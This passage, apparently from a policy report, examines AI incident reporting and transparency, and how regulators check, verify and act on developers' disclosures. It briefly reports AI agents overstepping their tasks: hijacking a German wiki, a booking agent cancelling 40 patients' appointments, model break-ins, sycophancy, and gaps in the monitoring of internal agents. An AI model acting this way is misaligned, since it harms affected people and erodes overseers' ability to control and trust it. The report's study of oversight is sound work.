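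The better platform reports already followed three of the principles. They put the information in one place (centralisation), arranged it under predictable headings (structure), and explained it to readers with different backgrounds (contextualisation). Platforms generally did worse on the other three:

- **Independent specification:** someone other than the company decides what the report must include. Otherwise the company can report only what makes it look good.
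- **Standardisation:** all companies use the same layout and indicators, so that readers can compare or combine their reports.
- **Methodologies:** the company explains how it calculated each figure, for example whether one person with two accounts counts as two users.

Bommasani and colleagues propose that every developer report on the same 100 indicators, covering how it built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A developer that withholds an item should keep its heading in the report and, where possible, give a reason. They also recommend estimating total violations from random samples.

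Only about a third of the indicators concern distribution and use, so much of such a report would describe how the model was made. That information is useful for questions about copyright or energy but helps little in assessing harm after release. The proposal was also ambitious for its time, since for 18 of the 100 indicators, including several on usage and impact, the team found no major developer that disclosed the information.

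The second proposal starts from the reader. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and nine colleagues sort information by who should receive it:

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, including training methods, applications and usage statistics | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
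| Safeguards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. A company could also share certain information with only some government bodies, or remove its name from reports that go to competitors and experts. The framework acknowledges that removing the name may not work, because readers may recognise a company from the tests it describes.

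This division protects trade secrets, but it keeps experts from working out how often harm occurs. Governments and experts both receive descriptions of incidents, while only governments receive usage statistics. An expert who learned of 41 near misses would not know whether agents had taken 260 million actions or 260,000. Everyone who receives the harm counts should also receive the total use, at least as a rounded figure.

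The two proposals are compatible. Bommasani and colleagues propose a better way to choose a report's contents, and Kolt and colleagues a better way to handle details that would be dangerous to publish.

### What developers must already report on a schedule

| Scheme | How often | Who receives it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
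| EU Code of Practice | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office | The case that the model's risks are acceptable |
| OECD framework for the G7 process | Yearly, voluntary | The public | Answers to questions about managing risk |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months, under its own policy of February 2026 | The public, with some parts removed | The company's view of the overall risk from its models |
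| EU Digital Services Act | Every six months for the largest services | The public | Moderation decisions, error rates and staffing |

SB 53's summaries would fill almost none of the sample's rows. They cover catastrophic risk from a developer's use of its own models, not fraud by customers. The law also exempts them from public records requests. They fit the law's general approach, which Ziosi et al. call "trust but verify" in their Carnegie report. Developers choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymous totals on critical safety incidents.

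Under the EU Code, an updated Model Report lists what changed and why, which makes successive versions easy to compare. It has to show that risks are acceptable, and a developer can do that largely with test results. A developer can skip an update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, which saves paperwork but leaves no record that the period was uneventful.

The OECD launched its framework in 2025 to follow up on the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. Companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects such as identifying risks, security and handling incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Most of the questions are about how a company does something, and a company can answer them all thoroughly without giving any harm rates.

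Risk reports written by developers explain how they reached their judgements, which a table of figures would not do. But the developers decide which risks to discuss and how to measure them, so a regulator would want both a reasoned report and a fixed set of figures.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

One chatbot now has reporting duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services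 Act*. (Stanciuc's article gives the end of November.)

ChatGPT had lighter duties before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI has treated it as an online search engine in its DSA reports since 2024. The designation adds requirements for risk assessments, independent audits, data access for researchers and a public archive of advertisements.

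It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of search users at 159.1 million and note that these are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. If someone asks for a scam message and the model writes it without searching the web, OpenAI might leave that conversation out of its figures. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has yet to settle the question.

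The DSA's existing reports show why a detailed format is worthwhile. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in the first round, X disclosed more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. A worldwide total would not have shown this disparity. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a table of detector sensitivity by language.

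### How much developers disclose

Two reviews have measured what developers make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

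The average final score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the indicators changed. The team added 55 new ones, kept only nine the same, and deliberately made some stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, had published its energy use and carbon emissions a year earlier but no longer did.

The 13 companies averaged 25% on usage data, 29% on impact and 43% on post-deployment monitoring. Six of them, including Google and Meta, scored zero on usage data. Anthropic did better, partly because it had published an analysis of a million conversations. Writer, which sells to businesses, scored highest, with 100%, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The scoring rules probably explain this, since a company can earn a point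 by stating that it lacks the information and naming the organisation that holds it.

The seven indicators behind the 43% score for monitoring mostly cover procedures, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find faults, has a process for disclosing incidents, and lets users send feedback. A company could score well on them without publishing how often anything goes wrong.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how much disclosure has improved. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The report reviews more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations, nine of which are also in the index. It divides four practices into 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*) and rates the progress of the leading organisations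 and of the rest between 2025 and 2026.

| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

(The web page has two versions of this table, which disagree about the rest of the field on usage information.)

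"Significant" progress on usage is consistent with the index's low scores. The index measures how much developers disclosed about models that were current in May 2025, whereas Partnership on AI rated later changes and separated the leaders from the rest. The review found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. But the prevalence of misuse remains unknown, apart from reports of child sexual abuse material. The sample's row on fraud therefore contains information that developers still rarely provide.

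In their earlier review, Tanjaya and Pratt blamed slow progress partly on a lack of common standards and on poor incentives. A company that publishes an honest harm rate gets bad headlines that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing. Requiring all companies to publish this rate would remove much of that disadvantage.

### Public and confidential versions

Some of what regulators need would help attackers. If the service published its detector's sensitivity for each type of scam message, fraudsters would learn which wording to use. Details of near misses can reveal weaknesses that engineers haven't fixed, and business customers may object to being identified in a report. Companies are also likely to be more candid with a regulator than with the public.

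People who rely on a chatbot can't use a private report to judge it, and outside researchers can't find errors in the report. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it considers insufficient for public trust. Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires little public information specifically from developers of foundation models, and that the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing more.

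Companies sometimes overstate the conflict between openness and security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe in general terms how they prevent theft of their models, evidently without revealing too much. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

The best arrangement is probably one report in two versions with identical numbering. The public version of the sample could contain every row as it stands. The confidential version would add the sensitivity for each type of fraud, a description of each near miss and the names of affected customers. Where the company removes something from the public version, it should leave the heading and state the reason, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Readers would then know what to ask for, and the regulator could judge whether the reason was good.

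### How often to report

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should follow a calendar or a change in a model's capabilities, and whether governments should receive them more often than other readers. US financial rules, as Bommasani and colleagues describe them, require both scheduled and event-driven reports. Listed companies file comprehensive reports every year and every quarter, and a separate report after a sudden event such as a bankruptcy.

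Reporting more often makes each figure less precise. In a typical week, the service's reviewers would find no frauds among the unflagged conversations they read, so the weekly estimate of the detector's sensitivity would usually be 100%. They would find about three in a quarter and about 13 in a year. But the company may replace its model several times in a year, so readers would learn little about the version in use from an annual average.

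Quarterly reports are a reasonable compromise for a service this large. Surveys of slow effects, such as isolation, can be annual because these effects take months to appear. A small deployer like the pharmacy could report once a year, since it has fewer conversations and fewer staff to sample them. The company should issue an extra report when it releases a substantially different model. None of these schedules should delay an incident report, which has its own deadline.

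### How a report can comply and say little

Suppose the service starts counting a conversation as help with fraud only if the user names a victim. If 60% of the cases meet the new definition, the published rate falls from 0.99 to 0.59 per 10,000 even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. A footnote mentioning the new definition might satisfy the rules, but a regulator can require the company to report the rate under both definitions for at least one period, so that readers can see how much of the fall comes from the change in definition.

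Counts without a denominator are more common. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* states that the video-generation company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. Staff had reviewed all the flagged content, which makes the figure more credible than an unchecked count. But the same passage doesn't give the number of uploads or requests Runway scanned, so a reader can't tell whether 516 is a lot. Sometimes a law causes the problem, as with California's yearly count of crisis referrals, which leaves out the number of users.

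A report of zero detections should also state how much of the data was checked. In its annual integrity report, Stability AI gives the number of instances of child abuse material detected in its training data as "0%". The company had checked "a subset" of its current data against lists of known abuse images. The result is fairly reassuring about known images if the subset was 90% of the data, but much less so if it was 1%. A clearer entry would be "no matches in the 40 million images checked, out of 50 million", with the company's real numbers in place of these.

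Selected examples can mislead even when each one is accurate. The service could describe three fraud rings it broke up and omit the 49,000 or so conversations that led to no action. It could also discuss only whichever harm had declined most that quarter. A fixed list of harms prevents this if the company can't drop one after a bad quarter. The *Annual Progress Report* (2025) from Thorn, a non-profit, uses a similar approach for child safety. It arranges its findings under the commitments that AI companies have made, which makes an omission easier to notice than in a report whose headings each company chooses.

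Long descriptions of policy can also pad a report. Tech Coalition's *Trust*, an industry framework for reporting on child safety, has three headings: policies and practices, processes and systems, and outcomes. All three are useful, but a company can write at length under the first two without having measured anything. All 13 companies in the index explained which uses they allow and forbid, but most disclosed little about how people use their models.

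A regulator can make such reports harder to write by requiring every company to report the same few figures, including total use, a harm rate with its range, the size of the reviewed sample and the share of use that nobody monitored. A company that doesn't know a figure should write "unknown" and say when it expects to have it. That entry is more useful than a confident paragraph about the company's commitment to safety, because the regulator then knows what to ask for next.

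## How a regulator checks reports and acts on them

On 25 March, the EU's AI Office receives the developer's first report on the hospital booking agent that cancelled 40 patients' appointments to make room for one user. Its officials have to decide how soon to study the report, whether to believe it and what to make the developer do. AI regulators have little experience of this. Most of the evidence about this work comes from a simulation, the AI Office's first months of enforcement, and older reporting systems for medicines and vehicles.

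### Deciding which reports to read first

An official can roughly sort reports in minutes by checking whether anyone is still in danger and whether a quick order would help. The developer cut off the agent's access to this hospital on 10 March, but the same agent may be booking appointments elsewhere, so the report shouldn't wait long. The official should also merge reports about the same fault, so that complaints from three hospitals become one large case.

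Sorting matters more when a regulator receives more reports than its staff can handle. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator with enough staff for half the work. Each month, it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing events, and 5 from experts. The simulation gave each report a handling time, a potential damage, and a score from 0 to 1 for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem, called "accessibility". Expert reports tended to involve the most damage and take the longest. With the paper's settings, experts filed 12% of the reports but accounted for about 35% of the work.

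The priority score combined two of these values:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

A problem that most users could encounter (0.8), with damage of 100, scores about 4.4. A problem that few users could encounter (0.2), with damage of 2,000, scores about 6.0, so it takes priority.

The team ran each of four sorting policies 100 times. Each run covered 15 simulated months, and the team used the first three months only to set the regulator's capacity.

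| Policy | Average potential damage of the reports handled | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | Serious reports that arrive behind many minor ones |
| Random order | 205 | Serious reports that happen not to come up |
| Highest priority first | 559 | Everyday problems that ordinary users report |
| Priority with variety | 458 | Many of the same everyday problems |

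When the regulator handled the highest-priority reports first, the average damage in the reports it handled was three times as high as under first come, first served. But each report also took about 30% more staff time, so the regulator handled fewer of them.

Every policy for choosing which reports to review first introduces a bias. First come, first served favours whoever files most, and a company could exploit that by hiding one embarrassing report among hundreds of trivial ones. Random order favours nobody, but it gives a report about a power station no better chance of early review than one about a rude reply. Ranking by priority favours whatever the scoring formula rates as serious. Selecting for variety spreads attention across types of risk, but it depends on the list of types, and a new harm may not fit any of them.

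Cebrian and colleagues also let reporters react to how the regulator treated them. If staff handled an unusually large share of a source's reports, that source became more willing to report. Otherwise, it became less willing. Under priority sorting, experts became more willing to report, while ordinary users and public testers gave up. Security problems became rarer, but neglected problems such as poor content moderation returned. A regulator could mistake the lack of reports from users for an improvement.

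These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers decided in advance that expert reports involve more damage, so the simulation can't show that experts find the worst problems. They also chose how reporters would react. As a check, they applied two of the policies, priority and first come, first served, to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that software had marked as toxic. Priority sorting again brought the high-scoring cases forward. But the damage score was based on how toxic the language was, so a polite answer recommending a fatal dose of a medicine would score close to zero.

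A mixture of selection policies is probably safest. A regulator that can study 40 reports a week might choose 30 by severity, 6 from types of harm it has recently neglected and 4 at random from the rest. The random ones add up to about 200 a year. If 10 of those turn out to be serious, then about 5% of the reports the scoring formula ranks low are serious, and the regulator should revise the formula. Telling every reporter what happened to their report takes little effort and should keep more of them reporting.

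### Finding the gaps in a report

The official next checks whether the report makes sense on its own. The developer says the incident began on 3 March and was detected on 10 March, so the official should ask why no monitor detected 40 cancellations for a week. If the developer doesn't mention other hospitals, the official should ask whether anyone has checked them.

The official can check other records for what the report leaves out. Suppose the hospital's calendar shows 46 cancellations from the agent's account, six more than the report lists. The extra six may come from a second user's session or from entries missing in the developer's logs, and either would change the investigation. The official can also compare developers. If one company reports 50 near misses per 100 million agent actions and a similar company reports none, the second may have better safeguards or worse monitoring.

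The Commission's comments on an OpenAI incident report show what it looks for in such reports. OpenAI's agents had turned a disused German-language wiki into a chat forum, writing about 18,000 posts in two months before outside researchers found them, and OpenAI eventually reported the incident. In The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

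### The EU's formal questions

When a report leaves a question unanswered, an official can call the company. The European Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and that it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

A formal request for information puts more pressure on the company. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for such a reply as for breaking the Act's main rules, so a company won't necessarily save money by hiding a violation.

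The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, which include reporting serious incidents.

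Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, listed three subjects in October: security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office can compare companies by sending many of them similar questions. Before any developer has reported an escape, for instance, it can see which ones monitor agents in internal tests.

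The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

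These questions are useful because officials can check the answers against other evidence. If a company reports three incidents, officials can compare that number with reports from the organisations affected. A general question such as "Do you take security seriously?" would produce a long answer that officials could not check.

By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models in internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

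### Checking the answers

A company's reply to a formal request is still its own account. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

**Audits of records** can find incidents missing from the company's list if the auditor takes alerts from the monitoring system and checks whether the serious ones were listed. An auditor who starts from the list can only check the incidents already on it. If 5% of the serious alerts are missing from the list, a random sample of 60 serious alerts has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. The regulator should choose the sample, because a company that chooses it can avoid its worst records. Auditors can read conversations on the company's premises with names removed,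 which limits the harm to users' privacy.

**Whistleblowers** can report what never entered the records, such as a manager's decision to call an incident minor. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, a complaint tool, and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reports. A whistleblower may know only part of what happened, so officials should use a tip to decide which records to request, not as proof.

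**Tests of the live service** let a regulator check some of a company's claims independently. The fictional quarterly report put the fraud detector's sensitivity at 91%, with a range of 77% to 98%. A regulator could hold 200 scripted conversations about fraud through ordinary customer accounts, then ask the company which ones the detector had flagged. If it had flagged 140, its sensitivity in the test would be 70%, with a range of about 64% to 76%. That would mean either that the scripts were harder to detect than real frauds or that the company's estimate was too high.

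Measuring sensitivity with test accounts takes much less work than measuring it from real traffic, because the regulator wrote the conversations and knows which ones are fraudulent. This method can't show how common fraud is, and it works only if the company can't recognise the accounts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission demand deeper access to a model, which can include its weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so the developer can't prepare for the testers' questions. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

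The two kinds of test complement each other. Testing through customer accounts shows what the product does with its filters and hidden instructions in place, while testing with internal access can show what the model would do if those safeguards failed.

### Reports that do not depend on the developer

OpenAI, the AI Office and everyone else responsible for monitoring missed the agents on the German wiki. A regulator that relies only on developers' reports will miss whatever developers fail to notice or choose not to disclose, so regulators also need reports from others.

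Public incident databases are the easiest source to use. Volunteers submit events to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers them from news coverage. Cebrian and colleagues found that the OECD's monthly count rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. Raw counts like these can't show whether AI became more dangerous. A regulator can search the databases for earlier cases that resemble a new report, but they rarely include harms that nobody wrote about.

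In adverse event reporting, users and professionals describe harm directly. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends it because private companies hold most of the information about how AI performs after release. The same researchers and a colleague wrote a longer paper, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al.), which draws on 21 studies of US reporting systems and compares the designs of 11 of those systems. It recommends a mixed system, in which the main developers must report a narrow set of severe events and anyone else may report less serious ones.

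The paper also recommends extending existing reporting channels where possible. Reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already collects reports of device failures. Doctors would not need to learn a new system, and FDA staff would know which failures are medically serious.

Researchers' flaw reports describe weaknesses that others can reproduce, sometimes before they have hurt anyone. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing their findings. A regulator can test such a claim within an hour. But researchers can report only what they can see, and many hesitate to probe a product if the company might close their account or sue.

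| Source | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Show whether something similar has happened before | Depend on what journalists and volunteers notice |
| Users and professionals | Describe harm that happens outside the chat | Often can't tell which model was involved or whether it caused the harm |
| Researchers | Show how to reproduce a failure | Can't see most private use |
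| Company staff | Reveal what managers knew and decided | Risk their careers by speaking |

Writing for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue in their response to New York's RAISE Act that recent developments make independent reporting urgent. The Act decides which models to cover partly by the computing power used in training, but a small model that controls someone's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one used only for chat. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

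They also argue that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They want infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, common standards for analysing incidents, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. The wiki supports their argument that outsiders need a way to report incidents, because outsiders found it. The wiki is less useful for estimating how many incidents an independent system would catch, because nobody knows how many similar cases remain undiscovered.

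### Ordering a correction and passing on the lesson

Once officials understand the cause, they have to choose a remedy. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If a developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

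For the booking agent, a useful commitment would be specific enough to test, unlike "improve safety". The developer could commit that, by a fixed date, it will block the agent from changing other patients' appointments and show no such changes in 3,000 replays. By the rule of three, that result would put the failure rate in such tasks below about 0.1%. Officials should run some of the replays themselves and check the hospital's records again a few months later, because an update could undo the fix.

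Withdrawing the whole model would also disable thousands of unrelated products, perhaps including the pharmacy's chatbot. Disabling only the agent's ability to cancel bookings would remove most of the danger with much less disruption.

Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures first, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it later learns that the developer's information was incomplete.

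The last step is to warn others. Other hospitals may use the same booking software, and other developers may reward their agents for completed bookings regardless of who loses a slot. A notice could describe the failure without naming the hospital or explaining how to exploit the flaw. Gailmard and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity, where a US government programme warned more than 7,600 organisations about specific weaknesses in their systems. Such warnings are more useful than an annual summary of everyone's failures.

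### Lessons from medicines

US drug safety reporting shows that a very incomplete system can still be useful. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about the side effects they learn of, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from several countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases.

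The reports have nonetheless helped identify dangerous drugs. Between 1969 and 2002, the FDA collected about 2.3 million reports on some 6,000 drugs, and more than 75 drugs left the market because of safety problems. One was the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, withdrawn in 2001. The FDA had received 16 to 80 times as many reports of fatal muscle breakdown per prescription for cerivastatin as for rival drugs of the same type. Under-reporting could explain that gap only if doctors had been at least 16 times as willing to report these deaths for one drug as for another.

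Cerivastatin was unusually easy to identify as the cause of an injury. The injury was rare and distinctive, pharmacies recorded which drug each patient took, and prescription data supplied a denominator for the injury rate. Foundation models offer few of these advantages. Someone who loses money after bad advice from an app may not know which model it used, and the developer may have since replaced that model. The loss also looks much like any other. Voluntary reports about AI will therefore work best for detecting strange and severe failures, and poorly for detecting small increases in common harms.

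An AI reporting system should ask for the product, date and time, because these let the deployer find the model version in its logs. It should also recruit professionals who see many cases, such as bank fraud teams and emergency doctors, because they can recognise when something is unusual in a way that a single user can't.

### Lessons from driverless cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Companies initially had one day to report a serious crash, and since June 2025 they have had five. Fixed deadlines give officials a chance to examine the vehicle and video and interview witnesses while the evidence is fresh.

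However, the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. A company with 60 crashes in 30 million miles has 2 crashes per million miles. One with 10 crashes in a million miles has five times that rate, but looks safer in a list of crash counts. Researchers can calculate rates only for the companies that publish their mileage voluntarily.

A prompt report can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

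Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines were small for a company of its size. California had hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, which stopped it from running its service there. The state's vehicle regulator said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, so authorities have good reason to compare what a company has told each of them.

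Vehicle crashes are easier to report than most AI harms. They happen at a known place and time, often in front of witnesses, and one company usually holds the vehicle's data. When a chatbot feeds someone's delusions for three months, there is no obvious event to report, and the evidence may be spread across the user's phone, the deployer and the host. Crash rates can be measured per mile, but AI use has no exact equivalent, because a thousand requests for recipes carry less risk than a thousand bank transfers by an agent. AI regulators could copy crash reporting's fixed deadlines and penalties for incomplete reports, but they would need to calculate incident rates separately for different kinds of use.

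### Cost, staffing and conflicting rules

The most practical objection is that nobody will read the reports. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has requests out to more than 30 companies, some with thousands of employees, so that is roughly one safety specialist per company. Fortune reports that the EU has since begun adding 38 people. Even so, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. American regulators have had fewer resources. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million.

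Collecting reports that nobody reads can be worse than not collecting them. Companies spend money on them, the public assumes someone is checking, and a company that is never asked about its reports learns it can be careless. The best solution is to limit mandatory reports to what staff can handle and expand later, as Gailmard and colleagues recommend. The regulator could also publish how many reports it received, how many it reviewed and how long each took, so that a growing backlog would be visible.

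AI models could help merge duplicate reports and suggest priorities. The regulator would have to check a random sample of the models' decisions, as with any other detector, and should avoid relying on a model from a company it supervises.

Stanford HAI argues that a reporting system doesn't necessarily need massive new spending or a new agency, because governments can start small and work with partners. This is persuasive for the reporting form and the database, which are cheap. Reading the reports and investigating the serious ones is more useful, but it takes skilled people, whom AI companies can usually pay more than governments can.

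Companies also complain, with some justification, that the rules conflict, because New York, California and the EU set different deadlines and recipients for reports on the same event. A shared form would help. It could have common fields for dates, systems and harm, plus a few for each authority, so that a developer could fill it in once and send it to every authority whose law applies. This would reduce paperwork and make it easier for authorities to notice when a company had told them different things, though it would not settle disagreements about what counts as an incident.

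## When monitoring justifies confidence

A regulator who has checked a company's report and found nothing wrong still has to decide whether the company is running its model well or failing to notice problems.

Confidence that people are using a model responsibly is justified when it rests on evidence that would have looked different if they weren't. Without such evidence, it is just reassurance. A company's statement that it takes safety seriously can only reassure, because a careless company would publish the same statement.

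Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then receives a report of no incidents. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would send such a report, the chance that this company is careful rises from 50% to 51%. If audits and good monitoring meant that only 10% of careless companies could send one, the same report would raise the chance to about 90%.

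Verification matters more than the wording of a disclosure. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to produce better evidence in the meantime, but a company's disclosures can do that only if someone can catch a false one.

### What a year without reports proves

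Suppose serious incidents happen independently, at a steady average rate, and each has a probability d of ending up in a report. If the average is N incidents a year, the chance of a year with no reports is e^(−Nd), which falls to 5% when N × d is about 3. After a year without reports, an average of up to about 3/d incidents a year is therefore still consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence. (With perfect detection, this is the rule of three.)

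| Chance that an incident ends up in a report (d) | Highest yearly average consistent with no reports |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 60 |

These limits apply to the underlying rate. The limit on the number of incidents that actually happened in the year is slightly lower, and the difference is larger when d is high. At a d of 0.9, two incidents would both go unreported only 1% of the time, so there was probably at most one. At a d of 0.2, the limit is 13.

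A company that reports incidents can deserve more confidence than one that reports none. If a company with a d of 0.8 reports 12 incidents in a year, its true average is probably between 8 and 26 a year. A competitor with a d of 0.05 that reports no incidents could be averaging 60 a year. The competitor may still be safer, but nobody can tell from its report.

A single value of d can also hide a blind spot. A company might measure d as 0.9 using English conversations, but if its monitors can't read Turkish, a year without reports puts no upper limit on the number of incidents in Turkish.

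### Measuring the chance of detection

Rao and colleagues found that the market for AI monitoring tools was growing quickly while validated methods were still at an early stage. A company can therefore buy a monitor more easily than it can find out how much the monitor misses.

A company can estimate d, the share of incidents that reach the person who files reports, by staging harmless imitations of incidents without warning the staff on duty and counting how many reach that person. If 45 out of 50 do, d is about 0.9, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. If only 10 do, d is about 0.2, with a range of 10% to 34%, and the upper limit on incidents after a year without reports could be anywhere from 9 to 30, so a cautious reader would use 30.

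The test cases should go through the whole process, because a detector can flag an incident that a busy engineer dismisses. Test cases also resemble incidents somebody has already imagined, so the real d for unfamiliar incidents is probably lower.

Another way to estimate how many incidents monitoring misses is to compare independent sources, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 minor incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the 30 that outsiders reported, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100, give or take 30. The two lists together contain 58, so both groups missed about 42.

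This calculation assumes that the two sources detect incidents independently. In practice, both tend to detect conspicuous incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. A company with no serious incidents on either list can compare near misses instead, although these may be easier or harder to detect than serious incidents.

Outsiders should also examine the monitoring itself, since a company's staff tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they built it. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Readers should assume a lower d until the company has fixed such gaps and tested the system again, even though a gap doesn't prove that anything went undetected.

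### Six links to check

An incident must pass through several steps before it appears in a report, and d is the product of the steps' success rates. The shares below are for a hypothetical company that can see only 30% of its model's use. Each is a share of the incidents that passed the previous step.

| Link | How it can fail | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone defined the harm | OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025 | 95% |
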